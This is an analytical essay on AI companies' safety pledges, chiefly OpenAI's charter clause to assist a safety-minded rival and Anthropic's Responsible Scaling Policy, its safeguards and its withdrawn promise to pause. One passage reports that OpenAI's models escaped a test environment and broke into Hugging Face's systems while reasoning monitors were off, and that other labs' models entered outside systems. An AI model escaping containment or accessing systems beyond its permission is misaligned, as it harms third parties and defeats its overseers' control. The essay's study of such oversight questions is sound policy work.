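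A merger with a safety-minded competitor looks a lot like what the clause promises, but the circumstances did not meet its conditions. Most observers thought Anthropic's models were weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so Anthropic was not about to reach AGI first. The directors had just dismissed the chief executive and needed someone to run the company. There is no public evidence that any of them invoked the clause.

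Toner came closest to the promise's reasoning. When executives warned that removing Altman could destroy OpenAI, she replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, the New York Times reported. The charter allows OpenAI to succeed without building AGI itself, but by helping the winner, and OpenAI could have given little help if it had collapsed.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Critics have since said the employees revolted because they stood to make money from OpenAI's growth. OpenAI calls the claim outrageous and says there is no evidence for it.

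Whatever their motives, the employees showed that a board can do little without them. If the directors had ordered OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic, the staff could have made the same threat to leave for Microsoft. If they had carried it out, OpenAI would have stopped, but its researchers would have kept competing at Microsoft, and Anthropic would have gained no time for safety work.

### The fight over the 2025 restructuring

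In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand its business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would lose control and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, to stop the plan.

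The letter listed six safeguards that the plan put at risk. One was the assist clause, which the signatories call the stop-and-assist commitment. They marked its future as "unknown", because OpenAI had not said whether the new corporation would honour the charter. They also argued that OpenAI's mission cannot simply be to build AGI, because the clause describes a situation in which trying to build AGI would work against the mission.

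In May 2025, responding to a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. But it presented falling behind as the main danger, quoting the charter's sentence about staying at the cutting edge and pointing to the billions that Google, Meta and Musk's company xAI were spending. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because its shares were unusual, and those who did invest had done so on condition that it change its structure. OpenAI had raised money in 2019 despite warning investors that it might never make a profit, but it now told the attorney general that it could not keep raising enough on such terms.

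The restructuring went through in October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' profits. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The signatories worry that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution.

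By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion. If OpenAI stopped competing and lost half its value, the nonprofit would lose about $100 billion, more than 700 times what donors had given it. The nonprofit's money is for charity, so its directors could sincerely tell themselves that the loss would fall on the sick people and scientists they had meant to fund. In 2018 the people deciding whether to step aside could not have made that argument.

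### A duty to publish the charter

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not block the restructuring, but both attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out OpenAI's agreement with the state. The next day, the Delaware Department of Justice announced a parallel statement of no objection in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

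Paragraph 4 of the California memorandum requires the new public benefit corporation (PBC) to publish the charter, and describes the charter as containing "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." The only act the sentence plainly requires is publication. OpenAI could keep the charter on its website, ignore a rival that met every condition in it, and still meet that requirement.

The sentence can also be read more strongly, as a description of how the corporation will behave. The attorney general states at the end of the memorandum that he is relying on OpenAI's representations. If OpenAI had already decided never to apply the assist clause, California could argue that the description was false when OpenAI signed the memorandum. Not For Private Gain takes the sentence to mean that the corporation has adopted the charter, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's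 office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

The same statement concedes the main weakness, which is that OpenAI has not put the clause in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with Delaware. The clause would have to be there to bind the corporation legally. Yet the statement's comparison of the old and new structures gives the clause a plain "yes" in both columns. That seems generous, because the old operating agreement ranked the charter's principles above profit, while the new certificate protects the mission but does not contain the clause.

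Paragraph 4 also refers to the charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI later puts on that page. The memorandum does not expressly require notice before OpenAI edits the page. Paragraph 19 requires notice of some changes to "the PBC Delaware charter", but that phrase refers to the certificate of incorporation.

Several other paragraphs are firmer, and some could bear on a decision to step aside.

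| Paragraph | What it requires | What it could do for the assist clause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The corporation publishes the charter | Keeps the promise in public view |
| 7 | The nonprofit approves any sale of material assets or change to the corporation's mission | Lets the nonprofit approve or veto a merger with a rival |
| 8 | On safety and security, the corporation's directors consider only the mission | Rules out lost profit as a reason to keep racing, if stopping counts as a safety issue |
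| 9 and 11 | A nonprofit committee oversees safety and can halt the release of a model | Could take OpenAI's new models off the market, but could not make it assist anyone |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission | Gives California warning of a merger |

These paragraphs would let a board that wanted to keep the promise treat a dangerous race as a safety issue, set shareholders' interests aside under paragraph 8, and have the committee hold back new models. If the board wanted to keep racing, it would say that competition is a matter of business strategy. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which view would prevail.

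The safety committee has used its defined power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group's review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, reports his testimony and notes that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted. The assist clause, by contrast, has no named decision-maker, and there is no comparable example of its use.

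### The April 2026 principles

Altman's *Our principles*, from April 2026, omits the clause, and many news outlets took that to mean OpenAI had deleted it. Euronews (2026), for example, said that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded competitor.

OpenAI had published a new document without changing its charter. On the day of the Euronews article, Willison noted that the charter had been the same since at least March 2019. In September, Not For Private Gain found the charter still on OpenAI's website, with the clause in it, and judged that OpenAI was complying with its duty to publish it. The clause is therefore still a public promise, which OpenAI has neither withdrawn nor recently reaffirmed. OpenAI may have kept the charter online partly because taking it down would breach paragraph 4 of the memorandum.

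The reports were more accurate about OpenAI's attitude. OpenAI had told California that the charter described the principles it would use, and six months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a different set. Euronews connects the change with a post on Altman's personal blog, in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people "do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring.

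This is a serious argument against the clause. In 2018 OpenAI feared a crowded race and promised to reduce the number of competitors by joining a careful leader. If the greater danger is that one company ends up with all the power, joining the leader makes things worse. Altman has an obvious interest in this view, because it gives OpenAI a reason to keep going. But the concern was already in the charter, which warns against concentrating power.

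OpenAI has also changed how it describes its task. *Built for broad benefit* sets the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" and announces a third phase, in which OpenAI will make advanced AI abundant and affordable. A company with that goal will find it harder than a research laboratory would to see how it could fulfil its mission by leaving the market and helping another laboratory finish first.

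### The case that the promise is now due

By late 2026, Anthropic's best public model led some independent indices of AI capability, and the heads of the leading companies were saying that AGI was close. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that text models were "going to go to AGI".

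These forecasts matter because the charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If Altman expects OpenAI to reach AGI within months and Anthropic is roughly level with it, he can hardly put Anthropic's chance of doing so within two years below half. Even a company three or six months behind would have most of the two years left. So by his own forecast, the example trigger has probably been met, at least if he and the charter mean the same thing by AGI.

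In a passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz point to an even earlier moment, in June 2025, when Altman wrote in a post that "the takeoff has started". They suggest that, by the charter's standards, this was arguably when OpenAI might have stopped competing.

OpenAI would also have trouble arguing that Anthropic is careless about safety, because Altman has said OpenAI would match a safety commitment that Anthropic had made about outside evaluators. He said this in September 2026, when he also backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

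The charter's drafters feared that precautions would be rushed in the last stage of a race, and OpenAI's own safety record supports that concern. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems that year, but the group considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

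### The case that it is not

The clause applies only if a rival comes close to AGI "before we do", and Altman's forecast was about OpenAI's own system. If he is right, OpenAI will get there first or at about the same time, and the clause will not oblige it to do anything. So although the forecast suggests the example trigger is close to being met, it also gives OpenAI its best reason to say that the rest of the condition has not been.

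Public rankings cannot show who is ahead, because they compare only released models and both companies keep stronger ones in-house. A lead can also change with the next release. Suppose Anthropic leads in October, OpenAI in December and Anthropic again in February. If OpenAI obeyed the clause at every change, it would stop, restart and stop again within five months, and could not help anyone. The promise makes sense only when a lead looks lasting, and a few points on an index are weak evidence of that.

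Altman may also be using a looser definition of AGI than the charter's. He spoke of a system he "would call AGI", which need not be able to do the physical work that the charter's definition covers.

OpenAI could also dispute that Anthropic is "value-aligned". OpenAI warned in its letter to California that AGI might end up with for-profit companies that have no charitable mission. Strictly requiring such a mission would rule out Google, Meta and xAI, and perhaps every large competitor. Anthropic could argue that it still qualifies, since its founders left OpenAI with safety demands much like those in the charter.

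Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Constantin reports that Amodei wants the US government to waive it so that AI companies can coordinate. If the companies need a waiver even to slow down together, it would be much harder to defend an agreement for one of the largest to leave the market and help another.

On the public evidence, the two-year condition looks close to satisfied, but nobody has shown that Anthropic will get there first. This doesn't establish that OpenAI is breaking its promise, but it is reason to expect some preparation from a company that meant to keep it. Preparing would take little effort and would not require OpenAI to give up any customers. It could name the people who would decide, say how they would compare its unreleased models with a rival's, and ask the authorities what kind of help would be legal.

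### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has talked to its rivals about safety. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Such talks fit the charter's general promise to cooperate with other institutions, but OpenAI can hold them without competing any less.

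OpenAI has said very little about the clause itself. Not For Private Gain found "little public indication" of how the company now regards it. In September, the group asked OpenAI to confirm whether it was still committed to the clause and to describe any steps it had taken to prepare for carrying it out. The group wanted this included in the first annual public report required by the California memorandum, which would be due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not yet published a report when the group made the request.

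## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic showed some restraint before it had a policy that required any. It had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but kept it for internal research and didn't release it until March 2023. CSET counted this delay as a sign of restraint. By waiting, Anthropic lost early customers and the chance to be first.

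In Quek's terms, the delay was a sunk cost. Rivals could learn something from it about Anthropic's priorities in 2022, but nothing obliged the company to make the same choice again. They could also suspect that Anthropic, as a young company, held back its product because it wasn't ready to serve millions of people.

Some people also believed, more broadly, that Anthropic would not push the frontier by releasing models more capable than anyone else's. The evidence for such a promise comes mostly from private conversations. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Ruben Bloom, a critic who says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier". Others say Anthropic gave that impression and benefited from it, although its official statements did not strictly imply it. By early 2026 its models were plainly at the frontier, and people who complained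 were told that Anthropic had never promised otherwise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thinks the talk of not pushing the frontier did more than the RSP to attract recruits who cared about safety.

If the promise existed, it was very weak, because nobody could point to a text to prove that it had been broken. The RSP seemed to fix this, since Anthropic wrote it down and published it.

### The promise of September 2023

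Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It was the first frontier safety framework, meaning a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a company's models to safeguards the company says it will apply. It covered only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

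Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50% on tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

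Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mostly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level, and deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used it. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could protect them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic also planned its tests to avoid passing a threshold by accident. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the warning sign at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that level were 600 units, the warning sign would appear at 100. If Anthropic tested at 99 units and found nothing, it would test again at 396, well past the warning sign but still short of 600.

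If a test gave a warning and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found the test had been too cautious, it could resume training after writing new tests and amending the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If the model had passed that level, Anthropic would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

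Anthropic's promise was far more exact than OpenAI's assist clause. Its trigger depended on tests of Anthropic's own models rather than a forecast about a rival. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board every quarter. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. But Anthropic's own staff would run the tests and decide what the results meant.

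In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the RSP. It also said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

### The escape clause grows

The main text of version 1.0 already had an escape clause. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and gave the example of a rogue state. An American competitor with weaker safeguards would not obviously have qualified. In a footnote on how it measured risk, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

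A year later, Anthropic adopted a much broader clause in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in a footnote to the paragraph on how the policy can change.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct could set it off | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any other frontier developer without equivalent safeguards |
| How great the danger had to be | A global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it | The other developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world |
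| Why Anthropic could relax | AI would help with the defence | Anthropic would add only a little to the risk |
| What Anthropic had to do | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

Anthropic could now set aside its safeguards merely because an ordinary competitor is careless or about to become dangerous. If it lowers them because one rival has none, a third company can cite both companies, and each can truthfully say that it is adding only a little risk.

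Other changes made a pause less likely. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a temporary substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping a model's weights on an isolated network. Anthropic expected to rarely need anything stricter. It also dropped the sixfold margin and the fixed tests, because the science of testing was too immature to support them. It would instead argue in writing that a model was still far enough from a threshold. The reason was sensible, but the change left outsiders with less to check.

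Version 2.0 was still demanding. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not have, the company had to stop training any model at least as capable.

### How firm people thought it was

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the broader escape clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. The company could also change the policy. Its board had to approve changes and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to help oversee the company, but the policy gave the Trust no veto.

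Many readers believed the promise was firmer than this, and some employees encouraged that belief. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause sentence. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. According to thezvi, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which stood at about 0% by April 2026.

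Hubinger has since said that he was describing the limits the policy set, without claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Thomas thinks critics have taken that exchange out of context. But he concedes that much of the first version's wording, and many employees' remarks in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He says this showed poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault.

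In 2023 people had good reason to believe Anthropic's promise to pause. The emergency clause was narrow, and Anthropic had rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too. The main weakness was that the board could rewrite the policy. After October 2024 a careful reader could have found the broader clause, but it was in a footnote, and Anthropic's introduction still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, was more consistent. His 2024 paper on if-then commitments suggested escape clauses for cases where a less careful developer is close to pulling ahead.

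### The safeguards of May 2025

The promise had its clearest effect on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some of the relevant tests. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution.

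To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users type and what Claude writes. They block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only content about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. It also paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's protections.

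To prevent theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. For instance, an employee who wanted access to a model's weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit gives the company time to notice a thief. If a model took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 could leave each day, copying it would take 100 days.

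These measures placed a modest burden on Anthropic. The company had expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its staff, and 5.2% were working on security or related jobs at the time. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement, says the classifiers needed only moderate extra computing. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, contains two outside estimates of the extra computing, one of about 1% and the other of around 4%, or possibly 10%. The classifiers also blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic (2026) later called the costs to the company reasonable.

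Eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 of the RSP, which Anthropic described as a minor revision, excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" one. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

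Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but one employee who put the weights online could give any number of people an unguarded copy. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard.

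In version 2.1, at the end of March, Anthropic had also withdrawn its 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published after Opus 4 launched, said that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. However, Anthropic had done part of this work. Version 2.1 also added a higher threshold for weapons, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protection.

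This episode is the best evidence that the RSP affected what Anthropic did. The company could have called its test results inconclusive and released Opus 4 with the old safeguards. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which is believable because a launch requirement gives busy teams a reason to cooperate on work that earns no money. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might eventually have built them without the policy.

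But the policy never severely tested Anthropic. Keeping the promise took a few per cent of its computing and some staff time, and Anthropic still released Opus 4. It also loosened the policy twice in the two months before the release. A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would make moderate sacrifices for safety, but would have learned very little about whether Anthropic would stop.

### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

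On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what Anthropic had promised to do alone is now in the second category, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also dropped its promise to make a detailed safety case once a model could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher.

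Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for employees to report violations anonymously, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures. It replaced the promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic made two substantial additions. It must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its own safety work, though it describes these as public goals and not hard commitments. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

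### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that AI is a collective action problem. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

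Suppose, to use invented numbers, that four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 18.5%. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 14.3%. This argument therefore requires the pause to make the other three companies more dangerous. If their chances rise to 7% each, the total is 19.6%, higher than before the pause. The break-even point is about 6.6% each, so the pause does harm only if the fourth company would have reduced each rival's risk by more than about a quarter by continuing to compete.

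Anthropic may have that much influence, but that influence would be hard to measure, and the company has a financial reason to believe in it. A pause in training would not end Anthropic's safety research, since it could keep studying the models it already had. Kaplan answers that Anthropic would probably lose its relevance as a company that understands the frontier.

The collective action problem already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company says three other things turned out differently from what it had hoped: governments acted slowly, American politics turned towards competitiveness, and some of the safeguards that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to provide. On the last point, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

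The tests also did not give clear answers. Claude had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and its results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but that is difficult with ambiguous evidence.

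Karnofsky argues more from the old policy's effects inside the company. He thinks nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely, so a company that makes them will sometimes have to do something burdensome that does little good. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, since that declaration could have meant a pause.

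The events of 2025 make it easy to believe that a promise to pause would make Anthropic's public account of the danger less reliable when it matters most. Suppose the company's testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. They can easily be cautious, as they were with Opus 4, if the consequence is only a classifier that uses a few per cent more computing. But they will face great pressure to judge the same evidence insufficient if the consequence is a two-year halt.

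Anthropic could instead have dealt with this incentive by giving the decision to someone who would lose nothing from a pause. Version 3.0 took a small step in that direction by requiring outside review of some Risk Reports. The requirement applies only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers can criticise the company's conclusions but cannot overrule them.

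Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It says it could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. An insincere company would probably have preferred that, because it would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

### The reaction

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had broken its word. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argued that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. He said that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

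Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment. He rejected the claim about regulation because he thought the policy was meant to show that such rules could work, and so make them easier to pass into law. He also said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. The promise to pause therefore remained public for more than a year after staff began to consider replacing it.

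Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because it had made it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but said the company should never have published it. He still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable, which is consistent with supporting the change, since the company could have been wrong to make the promise in the first place. thezvi took much the same view and thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had broken the old rules.

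A second loss is the value of a pause as an alarm. If a leading company stopped training because it thought its next model was too dangerous, governments would have reason to believe it, since few companies would give up so much for show. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report will get the same reaction if the company uses it to call the danger unacceptable and then justify going ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. But a pause based on ambiguous tests might have persuaded nobody, and Karnofsky feared that a company could lose credibility by asking for too much.

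Critics also feared that Anthropic had given other companies an excuse to weaken their promises. Many of those companies had modelled their policies on the RSP, and if the company best known for caution says it cannot promise to stop alone, others can say the same. Williams and Freund expect that some may weaken their promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they believed less was lost than other critics did. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the dangers, which they thought was the best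 option. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

They have reservations about Anthropic setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to leave out of its public reports. They also think it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for the work in its Roadmap, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. And they argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

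Their verdict on Anthropic's choice in 2026 is fair, but it applies less to the promise the company made in 2023. If two specialists in AI policy thought all along that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, a rival deciding whether it could safely slow down would have had no reason to trust the promise more than they did.

### The price of rewriting

Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The old promise was an attempt to tie hands in Fearon's sense. Its audience was Anthropic's own safety-minded employees, the researchers who had defended the company, and the press. Many of them objected, but they could only withdraw their trust, because the RSP set no penalty for a breach and gave no outsider the power to enforce it.

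The timing also made the withdrawal less damaging for Anthropic. In the earlier example of a company that breaks a sincere promise, the company lost 37.5 on average by breaking it, which was less than it would have lost by pausing. Suppose the company can also rewrite the promise before the trigger arrives, and would lose 15 from the resulting criticism. If the trigger has a 20% chance of arriving, the company's expected loss from waiting is 7.5, so it leaves the promise alone. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected loss is 22.5, so it rewrites the promise. Rewriting becomes the better choice once the chance passes 40%.

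A company keeps a promise with these costs while the trigger looks remote, and withdraws it as the trigger gets closer. Anthropic did roughly this. It kept its promise when that meant building classifiers, and withdrew it when it expected the next levels to require a pause or safeguards it could not provide. By its own account, it had not yet faced the choice between pausing alone and going ahead without adequate protection. Its leaders may have believed every part of the collective-action argument, but a company that cared only about money would have withdrawn the promise at about the same time.

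The critics' preference for an early and open withdrawal makes this problem slightly worse, though they are right that it is better than a secret breach. The more credit a company gets for its honesty, the less it loses by rewriting a promise, and the less reason a rival has to trust its next one.

A long notice period would have made the old promise harder to escape. If changes that weakened the policy took effect only a year after Anthropic announced them, the conditions for a pause could be met while the old text still applied, and rivals would have time to respond. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect but set no minimum notice, and version 3.0 allows it to publish them the same day. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0.

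## Promises that depend on what competitors do

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it kept three narrower promises that depend on its competitors. These promises, in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy, require Anthropic to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind, whereas its old escape clause let it do less if a rival was careless.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not adopt similar protections. It now starts from a lower level and promises to go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

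### Doing more if others do, or less if they don't

"I will be careful if you are" and "I will be careful unless you are careless" are the same promise only if each company can see exactly what the other is doing.

Suppose that a careful rival manages to prove its care half the time, and that outsiders catch a careless rival half the time. In all other cases the company making the promise learns nothing. The chance that it ends up being careful is then:

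| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Upward condition: careful only with proof of the rival's care | 50% | 0% |
| Downward condition: careful unless there is proof of the rival's carelessness | 100% | 50% |

Under either condition, a rival that chooses to be careful makes the company 50 percentage points more likely to be careful, so the rival has equally strong reasons to behave well. But the upward condition leads the company to race against a careful rival half the time, even though both would have preferred restraint. When evidence is poor, a downward condition is better at preventing needless races, but it is less safe for the company, which is careful half the time while a careless rival overtakes it.

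The two conditions also affect what rivals disclose. An upward condition gives a careful rival reason to publish evidence of its safeguards, and a downward condition gives a careless one reason to hide that it lacks them.

Companies usually promise to strengthen their safeguards if competitors do, but only reserve the right to relax them if competitors relax theirs. A rival thinking of cutting its tests therefore can't be sure that such a company will relax its safeguards in response. The company can decide when the time comes, and it will be most tempted to relax them when they are expensive.

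### What counts as "highly capable"

Two of the promises in Appendix A apply only to "highly capable" AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, defines this as a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and development. No later version seems to have appeared by mid-November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August.

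Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also cross the threshold if it observed or expected a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve at twice the usual rate. For the acceleration to count, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

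Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

Under the April test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the current rate of progress had to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Since July, it must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Suppose the expected rate is 10 points a year, the fastest past rate was 13, and the current rate is 22. That would meet the April test, which required 20, but not the July test, which requires 26.

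Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, but had found this hard to define. It decided that steady or slowing progress should not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That is a reasonable way to define a runaway process, but the stricter definition also postponed the point at which Anthropic's two promises to delay could apply.

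### The three scenarios in Appendix A

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as needed | It has such an argument, or no longer believes that its lead is significant |
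| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk for its own highly capable models | Yes, until it has matched them | It matches them. The duty presumably also lapses if the evidence about any of them fails |
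| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily | Anthropic names no end point |

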